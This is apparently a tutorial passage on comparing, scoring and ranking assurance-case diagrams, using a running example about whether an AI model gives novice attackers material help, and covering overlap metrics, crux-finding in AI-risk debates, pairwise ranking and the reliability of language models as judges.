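In diagram A, the outside experts' report (E2) supports G1, and the results after extra training (E3) support G2. The second team puts the report under G2 instead. Its diagram has no E3 but includes a comparison of prompt wordings (E4).

Once the arrows are known to mean the same thing in both diagrams, the main claims are the first thing to compare. Claims with identical wording can still differ in meaning. If the second team's glossary counted making an attack faster as "material help", its G0 would be a stronger claim than the first team's. When the wording differs, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, suggest asking whether the same person could accept both conclusions. If so, the two arguments don't disagree.

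Researchers applied this check to pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of pairs about existential risk, 37% about jobs and 26% about human relationships. An optimist who thinks AI companions help lonely people and a pessimist who thinks companies will use them to manipulate customers could both be right. Without checking for conflict first, someone comparing conclusions about relationships would spend most of their time looking for the source of disagreements that don't exist.

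The next step is to match the boxes by meaning. G0, G1, G2, E1 and E2 appear in both diagrams. E3 and E4 are both about getting the best performance out of the model, but they are different pieces of evidence, so they don't match.

Then compare the links:

| Link | Diagram A | Diagram B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G0 to G1 | yes | yes |
| G0 to G2 | yes | yes |
| G1 to E1 | yes | yes |
| G1 to E2 | yes | no |
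| G2 to E2 | no | yes |
| G2 to E3 | yes | has no E3 |
| G2 to E4 | has no E4 | yes |

The next step is to list what appears in only one diagram, here E3 and E4. The second team may have left out E3 because it doubted the results, thought them unimportant, or had never seen them. The diagram doesn't show which, so someone has to ask the team.

The last step is to look for the crux, a premise that would change your view of the main claim if you changed your mind about it. For each difference, you can ask both teams what they would think of G0 if they changed their minds about that difference. The placement of E2 probably isn't a crux. The report describes both what the experts tried and how the model did, so either team could accept the other's placement and still believe G0.

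E3 is more interesting. Suppose someone repeats the extra training and the model starts passing the tasks. The first team would give up G2, and G0 with it. The second team might reply that novices can't retrain the model, so the only abilities that matter are the ones a novice can bring out with a well-worded request. The teams would then disagree about G0, and the crux would be this:

> Could a novice make use of abilities that only extra training brings out?

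Neither diagram has a box for this question. The teams also read G2 differently. One takes "what the model can do" to include hidden abilities, and the other doesn't. This is the most important difference between the arguments, but comparing only the wording would have missed it because the two boxes match word for word.

Looking for the first difference is a sensible way to start, but that difference may not matter much. For example, someone reading the evidence in A and B from left to right would first notice that E2 had moved.

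### Turning the differences into scores

Researchers with hundreds of diagrams can't discuss each one with its author, so they calculate how much two diagrams overlap. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) includes two common scores. Both scores compare a diagram with a reference, here called diagram A.

Node recall is the share of the reference diagram's boxes that have a match in the other diagram. Five of A's six boxes have a match, so node recall is 5/6, or about 0.83.

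Edge F1 measures how far the two diagrams connect their matched boxes in the same way. It ignores any link to an unmatched box. That leaves four links in each diagram, and three of them are the same:

precision = shared links / B's links = 3/4

recall = shared links / A's links = 3/4

edge F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 3/4

If the links to E3 and E4 count too, each diagram has five links, three of them shared, and edge F1 falls to 3/5. Leaving those links out keeps the score for links separate from the score for boxes, but then a diagram that shared only two boxes with A, joined by the same link, would get a perfect edge F1 of 1. Edge F1 therefore means little without node recall.

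Graph edit distance is the smallest number of additions, deletions and relabellings that turns one diagram into the other. To turn A into B, you relabel E3 as E4, delete the link from G1 to E2 and add one from G2 to E2. The distance is 3 if every change counts as 1. If relabelling weren't allowed, you would have to delete E3 and its link and then add E4 and its link, and the distance would be 6. The distance also has to be compared with the size of the diagrams, because three changes matter much more in a diagram with six boxes than in one with 200.

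All these scores reflect E2's move, but they can't show which placement is right. They would be the same if B were the reference. Someone has to read the report to decide. It covers only about half of the tasks, so it is weak support in either place. Deciding which diagram is better overall also requires judges.

The scores also don't reflect how much a difference matters. Changing "no material help" to "some material help" in G0 is a single relabelling but reverses the conclusion, while moving E2 takes two changes and barely affects the argument.

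### When the boxes don't line up

The boxes in A and B were easy to match because the shared ones have identical wording. People working separately usually word their claims differently, and one person may split a claim that another leaves whole.

*The CASS Technique for Evaluating the Performance of Argument Mining* (Duthie, Lawrence and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem in argument mining, the use of computers to extract arguments from text. To test a program, researchers compare its analysis of a passage with a person's. Both divide the passage into segments and then mark where one segment supports or attacks another. If the person treats a sentence as one segment and the program splits it in two, neither the segments nor the links attached to them match, so a simple score penalises the same difference twice.

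The Combined Argument Similarity Score (CASS) avoids this by scoring the segments and the links separately before combining the results. The segment score penalizes a slightly misplaced boundary less than a missing one. The link score treats one segment that supports a claim as equivalent to two smaller segments that contain the same words and support the same claim.

The program matches segments using Levenshtein distance, the number of characters you have to add, delete or change to turn one piece of text into another. It compares every segment in one analysis with every segment in the other, pairs the two closest, and repeats this until no possible matches remain. Segments from different parts of the passage can't match, even if their wording is similar.

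For the links, the program goes through every pair of segments and records whether both analyses link them, neither does, or only one does. Researchers can turn these counts into an F1 score or into Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The choice makes a difference. The five boxes that A and B share form ten pairs. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, both diagrams link three of these pairs, neither links five, and only one diagram links each of the other two. They agree on 8 pairs out of 10. Each diagram links 4 of the 10, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and

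kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The edge F1 for the same links was 0.75. A reader who saw 0.58 in one paper and 0.75 in another might think the second pair of diagrams was more alike. Duthie and colleagues found that, of the eleven papers from a 2015 workshop that measured agreement between people, three used kappa, three used percentages, two used precision and recall, and three used something else.

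Only part of CASS works for diagrams about AI risk. Two teams that write their arguments from scratch have no shared passage, so the program can't use the position of the words to rule out false matches. Levenshtein distance is also a poor guide to meaning, since "The model can do the tasks" and "The model can't do the tasks" have opposite meanings but differ by only two characters. But scoring boxes and links separately and the rule about split claims are just as useful for diagrams.

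### Scores for diagrams written by language models

*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) also used scores like these to study assurance cases that several language models wrote about the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It compared the models' cases with each other because there were no human versions to use as a reference.

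Their simplest measure is the difference in how many boxes of each type two cases contain:

| Type of box | Two runs of the same model | Two different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subclaim | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Argument claim | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Argument subclaim | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Evidence | 0.89 | 2.90 |

The models differ most in how much evidence they call for, and Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the evidence is complete. That may be good advice, but evidence sits at the bottom of an argument, where there are usually more boxes than at the top, so the counts would tend to differ more there anyway.

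They also calculated graph edit distances. The two most similar models, phi4 and GPT-4o, had a distance of 3.26.

Counting boxes doesn't measure differences in their content. Diagrams A and B each have three claims and three pieces of evidence, so every difference in the table would be zero. An edit distance that ignored the text would also be zero, because B has the same shape as A with left and right swapped. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't assess whether an argument is logically valid.

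In their 2026 paper, Ikhwantri and Marijan had human cases to compare with. They used two existing collections of GSN arguments, from Sivakumar and colleagues and from Odu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had written cases for the same products as people:

| | Sivakumar and colleagues | Odu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human cases | 2 | 5 |
| Machine cases | 32 | 185 |
| Average boxes in a human case | 11.5 | 24.2 |
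| Average boxes in a machine case | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| Node recall | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Edge F1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

They conclude that language models capture the content of an assurance case more reliably than its structure, though there are reasons to doubt this. If it is true, a reviewer could focus on checking the arrows rather than the boxes.

The published matching formula pairs boxes one to one to maximize total similarity, but it sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a human box with no real counterpart is still paired with a machine box if one is left over. When the machine case has at least as many boxes as the human one, node recall is 1, whatever the boxes contain. When it has fewer, node recall is the machine's number of boxes divided by the human's. For Odu and colleagues' collection, the average box counts give 17.1/24.2, or 0.71, close to the reported 0.75. In the other collection,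 the machine cases are usually longer and node recall is almost 1, so the scores could mostly reflect how long the cases are.

The formula would pair E3 in A with E4 in B because no other nodes are left to pair. Node recall would rise from 5/6 to 1. Edge F1 would rise from 3/4 to 4/5 because the formula would treat the links from G2 to E3 and from G2 to E4 as the same. Setting a minimum similarity would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the minimum and check that it separates good matches from bad ones.

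The edge scores have problems too. The original collections contained only the text of the machine's boxes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the links afterwards. A model that drew the whole argument at once might link the boxes differently. Bad matches can also lower the edge score, since a link between two wrongly paired boxes is unlikely to appear in the other diagram. The score of 0.18 may therefore be partly due to a failure to match content, which is the opposite of what Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude.

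There are also only seven human cases, and no two are independent attempts at the same argument, so they can't show how closely two engineers would agree. If two engineers writing a case for the same product would get an edge F1 of 0.5 against each other, a machine that scores 0.5 is doing as well as an engineer.

The researchers also trained programs to predict which boxes a human author had linked. After training on human cases, the best program ranked a real link above a false one about 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on machine cases alone, the figure was only 67%. This is further evidence that the machine's links differ from people's, but some of the gap may come from the change of format, because the human cases here include 39 safety trees about drones, which aren't in GSN.

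Another set of programs had to tell whether a person or a machine had written a case. The abstract gives an F1 of about 0.94, and the detailed results for the standard models range from 0.96 to 0.98. The test set contained 61 machine cases and 11 human ones, so a program that always answered "machine" would have an F1 of about 0.92. Accuracy is more informative, because always answering "machine" would be right 85% of the time, while the best programs were right 97% of the time (two mistakes in 72 cases).

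That is a real improvement, but it isn't clear what the programs learned to recognise. All the machine cases are in GSN, and 39 of the 46 human cases are drone trees, so a program could do well by recognising the drone project's vocabulary. The researchers' analysis suggests that the programs relied more on the text in the boxes than on the links. They present the method as a way to flag cases for closer inspection, and say that it doesn't measure an argument's quality.

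### Finding the crux in a real disagreement

Overlap scores measure how alike two diagrams are, but people who disagree usually want to know which difference causes their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues looked for such differences in podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then turned each summary into chains of premises leading to conclusions. For each step, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models labelled every premise as one of five types, and recorded whether the guest had stated it or left it unsaid:

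| Type of premise | Example, in simplified wording | Share left unsaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current fact | Software checks can't give complete certainty. | 9% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually. | 5% |
| Causal claim | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages. | 32% |
| Definition | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual safety machine. | 40% |
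| Value judgement | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI. | 43% |

The interviews contained 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and 76% of them depended on at least one unstated premise. A comparison based only on what people said would leave out many of the definitions and values behind their arguments.

The models filled in unsaid premises by treating the guest's argument as coherent. This is reasonable, but it can produce a better argument than the guest had in mind. For instance, the models added a premise to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. This premise fits his argument well, but he might have been relying on something weaker.

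For existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. Of the resulting 9,182 pairs, 7,526 conflicted. They used the models to search each conflicting pair for incompatible premises, and then to check which of these conflicts were roots. A conflict was a root if it would remain even after the two people settled any one of the others.

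This improves on looking for the first difference, because it tries to separate the source of a disagreement from its consequences. Here is the result for Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people overstate the danger. The indented questions are the ones that depend on D1:

```
D1  Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
     |
     +-- D2  Can adding guardrails step by step make AI permanently safe?
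     +-- D4  Can anyone guarantee that the guardrails will hold?
     +-- D5  Does improving an AI system make it easier to control?
     +-- D7  Is AI safety like improving a jet engine, or like
             trying to build a perpetual motion machine?
```

D3  Could good AI systems undo the damage done by rogue ones?

D6  People have always found countermeasures to new technologies.
    Does that help if there is no second chance?
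```

This summary of a long disagreement is helpful, but some of it looks wrong. For D1, the models contrast LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually with Yampolskiy's that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Both could be true, since AI could improve slowly and never stop. The real conflict may be D5, about whether better systems are easier to control. D3 and D6 may also be a single disagreement, because both rest on Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

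A root also isn't necessarily a crux. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three separate routes, so he could concede D6 and still think the danger overstated. Yampolskiy's premises all belong to one combined argument, so losing one is more likely to change his mind. But people often have reasons they don't mention in an interview, so the only way to identify the cruxes is to ask LeCun and Yampolskiy how much their view of the conclusion would change if they were wrong about each root.

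Across all the pairs on existential risk, the roots were mostly about causes and the future:

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claim | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Current fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% |

Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so the 9,182 pairs contain much less information than 9,182 separate debates would. The differences between the two columns remain statistically significant after Koçak and colleagues account for this.

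Both sides often discuss what AI systems can do now, but they disagree more about what will happen next and why. If that's right, two people comparing their diagrams should begin with the causal claims and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. This makes it less likely that the language models created the pattern.

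The individual comparisons are less reliable than the overall pattern. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, not the comparisons. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time and attached it to the same premises 60% of the time. Even when the two models agree, both may be making the mistake that seems to have been made with D1. The guests on one podcast also don't represent everyone with an opinion about AI.

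Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments on each side by causal story, which makes it possible to compare whole camps. They found 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones about existential risk. In one pessimistic story, told by 12 guests, a superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people. In one optimistic story, told by 10 guests, there is no credible way to build a superintelligence soon. Someone could accept both stories and think that superintelligence would be very dangerous but is a long way off. A debate between the two camps would therefore make no progress until somebody asked when superintelligence might be built.

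What to do about a crux depends on its type. More research can narrow a disagreement about causes, and a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't. Evidence is less useful for settling other cruxes. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human contact. Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that feeling less lonely because of a machine is the same good as having company. Another study of loneliness would therefore probably not change either of their minds.

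## Ranking a set of diagrams with human and machine judges

Overlap scores show how alike two diagrams are, but not which makes the better argument. That takes judges, and a company may have several diagrams to rank. Suppose the company now has three for G0, the claim that the model gives novice attackers no material help. The new one, diagram C, is a copy of diagram A without E3, the results after extra training:

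| Diagram | Support for G1 (the model fails the tasks) | Support for G2 (the tests drew out what it can do) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | E1, E2 | E3 |
| B | E1 | E2, E4 |
| C | E1, E2 | nothing |

### What to ask, and whom

"Good" can mean different things when applied to a diagram, so the manager needs to ask the judges about one kind of quality at a time. For example, "Which diagram gives more reason to believe G0?" is a question about support, and a judge can answer it without believing G0.

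The right judges depend on the question, though nobody should judge their own diagram. Judging whether a diagram's claims are well supported takes someone who knows about hacking. A board member may be a better judge of clarity than a specialist who already knows what the boxes mean.

Language models can also take part, and they seem to find different objections from people. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a study in which eight practitioners developed assurance cases with a model that suggested objections. About 30% of the objections came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners. But the practitioners added only about a third of the model's suggestions to their cases.

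Judges may favour a diagram because a respected team drew it, or mark one down because they think a machine did. Removing the names helps, but the wording can still reveal the author, and it may have helped the programs that distinguished human cases from machine ones. The manager can ask the judges afterwards to guess who drew each diagram. If they guess no better than chance, hiding the names probably worked.

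Layout is fairly easy to control for. Someone redraws all the diagrams in the same software, and each judge sees them in a random order. Size is harder, because the extra boxes in a larger diagram may contain something important. One check is to add a copy of one diagram with a few extra boxes that repeat what is already there. If judges rank this copy above the original, they are rewarding size.

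Presentation can sway even experts. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) asks why he preferred the "worse" of two safety reports, and warns that AI writes persuasively. A language model's diagram might therefore get more votes than its evidence justifies because it is fluent.

The manager also has to decide whether judges should fill in a scoring sheet for each diagram or pick the better of two diagrams at a time. A sheet records what each judge liked and disliked, but one judge may give a 2 where another gives a 1 to a diagram they consider equally good. Comparing two diagrams avoids that problem, though it can't show whether either is good enough.

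### A scoring sheet with four lines

On the short sheet below, a judge gives each line 0, 1 or 2, using 1 for anything in between.

| Line | Question | Score 0 if | Score 2 if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Does the diagram follow the rules of its notation? | the argument is circular or has loose pieces | you find no faults |
| Support | How much reason does it give to believe the main claim? | a claim that the argument needs has no support | every claim has direct evidence and only small doubts remain |
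| Objections | Does it deal with the most serious reasons for doubt? | it leaves out a serious objection | it answers each one, or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Clarity | Can you explain the argument after one reading? | you can't say why the main claim should follow | you can explain every step |

The line on objections needs care because an author can list ten feeble objections and answer them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each defeater is there and how much damage it could do, which lets a judge ignore the feeble ones. Diagram A has no objections, so it would get 0 on this line even from a judge who liked its evidence.

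It's tempting to add up the four lines. Suppose two judges score diagram A like this:

| | Form | Support | Objections | Clarity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Judge 1 thinks the argument fails and Judge 2 finds it convincing, but their totals alone make them appear to agree. The company should ask them about this disagreement first. A total also lets good presentation make up for missing evidence.

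Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*, used a rule that avoids the second problem. They scored 150 diagrams that language models had drawn from teaching materials, rating each from 1 to 5 on logical organisation, connections and layout. A diagram counted as good only if it scored above 3 on every criterion. The company could similarly reject any safety diagram that scores 0 for support, however clear it is.

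Their results also give a reason to report each line separately, since a total would mix more reliable scores with less reliable ones. Two people scored each diagram. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa), was 0.83 for logical organisation, 0.68 for connections and 0.60 for layout. Agreement was lowest for layout even though that score came from counting specific faults such as crossed lines. The human evaluation took 100 hours of work, which helps explain why people want machines to do it.

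### Choosing between two diagrams at a time

Suppose ten judges each compare every pair of diagrams and say which gives more reason to believe G0. These votes are invented:

| Pair | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | 7 to 3 for A |
| B against C | 6 to 4 for B |
| A against C | 8 to 2 for A |

Each diagram is in 20 comparisons. A wins 7 + 8 = 15 of them, B wins 3 + 6 = 9, and C wins 4 + 2 = 6, so their win shares are 75%, 45% and 30%.

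The ranking is A, B, C, but it comes from only ten judges. If each judge chose by tossing a coin, the vote would split 6 to 4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time, so the votes give almost no reason to rank B above C. Even a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

The votes between A and C also help check the judges. A contains everything in C plus a result that supports G2, so C can't give more reason to believe G0. A judge who distrusts the extra result could call the two equal, but the two votes for C look like mistakes, perhaps made because C is simpler. No such relation is known between A and B, so a vote for B could be right.

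Win shares become misleading when diagrams face different opponents. Suppose a fourth diagram, D, is added late, and the ten judges have time to compare it only with A, to which it loses 6 to 4. D's win share is 40%, lower than B's 45%, but D has faced only the strongest diagram and did better against it than B did.

A Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each diagram a strength *s*, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring diagram *i* to diagram *j* is

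*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

Software then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Only the ratios matter, so we can set C's strength to 1, which puts A at about 3.8 and B at about 1.6. The model predicts that A will beat B 71% of the time, B will beat C 61% and A will beat C 79%, all within about one percentage point of the actual vote shares.

D won 4 votes to A's 6, so its strength is two-thirds of A's, or about 2.5. This puts D above B. Under the model, judges should prefer D to B about 62% of the time, although nobody has compared them. A hundred diagrams make 4,950 possible pairs, so being able to skip most of them saves a lot of work.

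The model relies on a single scale to explain all the votes. Suppose the judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 7 to 3. The model would give all three diagrams equal strengths, which looks like a tie, even though the judges had a clear preference in every pair. This can happen when people care about different things, such as evidence in one comparison and clarity in another. It's worth checking the raw votes for such loops before publishing a ranking.

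### Agreement beyond chance

If judges disagree with each other, their average score may not mean much. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, in the same way that Cohen's kappa does for two. Suppose three judges each pass (P) or fail (F) four diagrams:

| Diagram | Verdicts | Pairs of judges who agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | PPP | 3 out of 3 |
| 2 | PPF | 1 out of 3 |
| 3 | PFF | 1 out of 3 |
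| 4 | FFF | 3 out of 3 |

Overall, 8 of the 12 pairs agree, so the observed agreement is 0.67. Half of all the verdicts are passes. If the judges gave passes and fails at random in those proportions, two of them would agree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Therefore

kappa = (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.33

The judges have covered about a third of the distance between chance and full agreement.

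Cohen's kappa can be low even when judges agree quite often. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two experts' ratings of objections that a language model wrote to safety arguments. The experts gave each objection separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. For a car's cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 objections (56%). But both experts gave mostly 2s, so chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.02. Across all the scores for this system and one at CERN, kappa was never above 0.44.

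Human experts are therefore an imperfect standard for machines to match. Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training programs to score the objections, and report an average F1 of 0.84. They describe the scoring as objective, but they trained the programs on objections the two experts had agreed about. Matching the experts on those objections doesn't show who was right about the ones they disagreed on.

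Standard kappa also treats every difference as equally large. Suppose higher scores are worse, and one judge scores four diagrams 2, 3, 2 and 3 while a harsher judge gives them 3, 4, 3 and 4. Both judges put the diagrams in the same order, but Fleiss' kappa is −0.6 because their scores never match. Order matters in a ranking, so a researcher should also measure whether the judges rank the diagrams alike.

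### An experiment with four language models

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested whether language models can review assurance cases in GSN. They converted the diagrams for four human-written cases into structured prose. The cases included one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for part of a self-driving system.

Four models reviewed the cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each review covered one of SCSC's four review stages and ended with a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The researchers tried three ways of prompting the models:

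- a description of GSN and of what to check
- the same, with step-by-step instructions for reporting problems and suggesting repairs
- the same again, with an example of a case that a person had reviewed

They ran everything five times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. With four cases, four stages, four models and three prompts, this produced 960 reviews.

The average scores looked similar, falling between 2.5 and 3.75 for every model, prompt and stage. But Fleiss' kappa between the models ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of the twelve combinations of stage and prompt. Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. If one model scores four cases 2, 2, 4 and 4, and another scores them 4, 4, 2 and 2, both average 3.

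The low kappa suggests that a score of 3 from one model doesn't mean the same as a 3 from another, but it doesn't show that the models were guessing. DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest, and a consistently harsher judge lowers kappa even when all the judges rank the cases alike. Most averages were near the middle of the scale, so there may also have been little difference in quality for the models to agree about. Four cases are also too few to estimate kappa precisely.

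Yu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the reviews were any good. Someone with expertise in assurance scored all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Here are the averages over all three measures:

| Model | Description only | With steps | With steps and an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
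| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The steps helped every model a good deal. Yu and colleagues also recommend including the example, but adding it to the steps made almost no difference, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it.

A serious weakness of these scores is that they come from one person. Two assessors worked out guidelines together on a sample, but only one of them scored the full set. Rohlinger's two experts often disagreed about similar material, so another assessor might have ranked the models differently.

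Two of the cases also had known faults. The pump case used some labels twice, and the case for a messaging server had goals with nothing under them. The models usually found at least half of the repeated labels, and in one review GPT-4.1 found all five, but no model found every fault consistently. Two goals in the pump case were called G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked support when only one did.

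An ordinary program reliably finds every repeated label, so a language model isn't needed for this job. The models might be more useful for judging whether the evidence supports a claim. However, they hadn't seen the documents that the cases referred to, and they wrongly reported some of those documents as problems. A human reviewer without the documents would struggle too, so these errors partly reflect how the researchers set up the test.

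Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can assist reviewers but can't replace them. This conclusion is reasonable for these four models, all of which have newer successors.

### Do newer models judge better?

More recent experiments mostly concern other kinds of material. The closest is by Logacheva and colleagues, who gave their scoring sheet for diagrams to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored too generously and was poor at picking out weak diagrams, with an F1 of 0.53. When GPT-5.4 judged whether 600 diagrams were faithful to their source texts, it gave nearly all of them full marks, so its scores can't be used to rank most of them against each other.

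Other recent experiments have had mixed results:

| Experiment | What the models judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Chain of Risk* (2026) | how harmful a model's output was, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Kappa with people was 0.71 to 0.74 for whether the output was unsafe. |
| *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) | explanations of why software had failed | Agreement with people was high on causes and repairs, and lower on brevity. |
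| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) | reasoning about human rights cases | Correlation with people's average score was only 0.16 to 0.33. |
| *JudgeProfile* (2026) | which of two options was better | Seven models, some of them small, all agreed on 2 of the first 15 cases. |

Models seem to judge best when the question is narrow and the scale is well defined. "Is this output unsafe?" is easier to agree on than "Is this good legal reasoning?", for people as well as for models. But the experiments used different models and materials, so the wording of the question may not be the only cause of the difference.

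In the legal experiment, three models ranked the different set-ups in the same order, although each correlated only weakly with the human judges. Several models can therefore agree on a ranking without being right. There was also almost no correlation (0.08) between how comprehensive an analysis was and whether it predicted the court's decision correctly. A judge who rewards diagrams for looking thorough may likewise be mistaking thoroughness for correctness.

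Safety work makes this harder because it needs specialist knowledge. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) reports that language models are consistently unreliable judges on tasks that need such expertise, and says there has to be a way to identify the cases a person should check. Disagreement between models could be one way to identify them, as with Barrett and colleagues' panel.

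### The NASA critique

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models are useful for assurance cases. They found 14 works on the subject, 8 of which included some test of whether the idea worked, and concluded that nobody had yet shown that it did.

In some of the tests, models answered questions about the notation, such as how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, and a model can give them without being able to judge an argument. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce an argument or a list of objections that people had already written. But the originals came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating text from that data. The originals were also small academic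 examples that left out most of what a real safety case needs.

Parts of this criticism also apply to Yu and colleagues, who published later. Their cases came from published papers, and they acknowledge that some may have been in the training data. They also had no human reviewers assess the same cases for comparison.

Graydon and Lehman think it is essential to compare the machine with people who have good tools. If a model is useful because it has learned common objections, a printed checklist of those objections might help a reviewer just as much. They also point out that supervising a machine's review is a different task from doing one, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. The review is meant to make people think hard about the argument, but a tired engineer might approve the machine's verdict without doing so.

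They go further and say that language models produce "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of text produced without concern for whether it's true. This argument seems weaker, because a list of objections can be useful whatever its source, provided that someone checks it. Viger argues that a false objection creates false doubt, which wastes time but doesn't make anyone overconfident.

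That defence doesn't cover using a model as a judge, though. If a model suggests a silly objection, an engineer can reject it, but if it gives a bad diagram full marks, perhaps nobody will look at the diagram again. A company that wants to use a model in both ways should demand much better evidence for using it as a judge.

### Testing judges with planted faults

The most direct way to get that evidence is to give judges diagrams with known faults. You take a diagram that experts have checked carefully and make several copies, each with one fault added. Judges see these copies mixed with unaltered ones and don't know which are which. Diagram C, for example, is diagram A with one piece of support removed.

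The unaltered copies matter as much as the faulty ones. Suppose two judges each review 20 faulty copies and 20 good ones:

| | Faulty copies rejected | Good copies rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | 18 | 15 |
| Judge 2 | 14 | 2 |

Judge 1 catches more of the faults but rejects nearly everything. Of the 33 diagrams it rejects, 18 (55%) are faulty, compared with 14 of 16 (88%) for Judge 2. A company willing to recheck many good diagrams might still choose Judge 1. Without the good copies, the company wouldn't know how many good diagrams each judge rejects.

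A judge can also reject a faulty copy for the wrong reason, so judges have to say what the fault is, and someone has to check whether it matches the planted one. Language models may be able to do this checking. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether reports of security flaws in software matched the known flaws, and it agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports. In the other two, it rejected a correct match. Checking a match is much easier than finding the flaw, because the model is given the answer.

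The planted faults should cover every line of the scoring sheet. For diagram A, they could include:

- an arrow that makes G1 support itself through another goal
- a test report about version 2.0 of the model instead of 2.1
- a glossary in which "material help" changes meaning halfway down
- an outside experts' report in which the experts ran out of time

A program can find the first of these faults. Judges can find the last only if they read the report, so a test that includes it must give them the evidence as well as the diagram. Using new faults also answers part of the NASA objection, since a model can't have read about a fault that was only just invented.

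Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the person planting them must first think of them. The allergic reactions found with Hawkins's method in the insulin pump example would make a good planted fault today, but only because someone has already thought of them. A judge who finds 90% of the planted faults may therefore find a smaller share of the natural ones.

There's a rough way to estimate how many faults nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. With two reviewers, the estimate is

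faults found by the first × faults found by the second / faults found by both

Bloomfield tried this on objections that ChatGPT and Gemini raised to the same project report. He estimated that about 70 objections were possible, compared with about 40 on the list, though he stresses that this is speculation. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but models with similar training data will tend to find the same objections, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

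The two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study of fallacies marked 28 and 26 faults, with only 8 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 91 faults, about twice the 45 on their final lists. That is probably too high, because the reviewers agreed more than the count of 8 indicates. Still, it suggests that a search by two reviewers can't be assumed to be complete.

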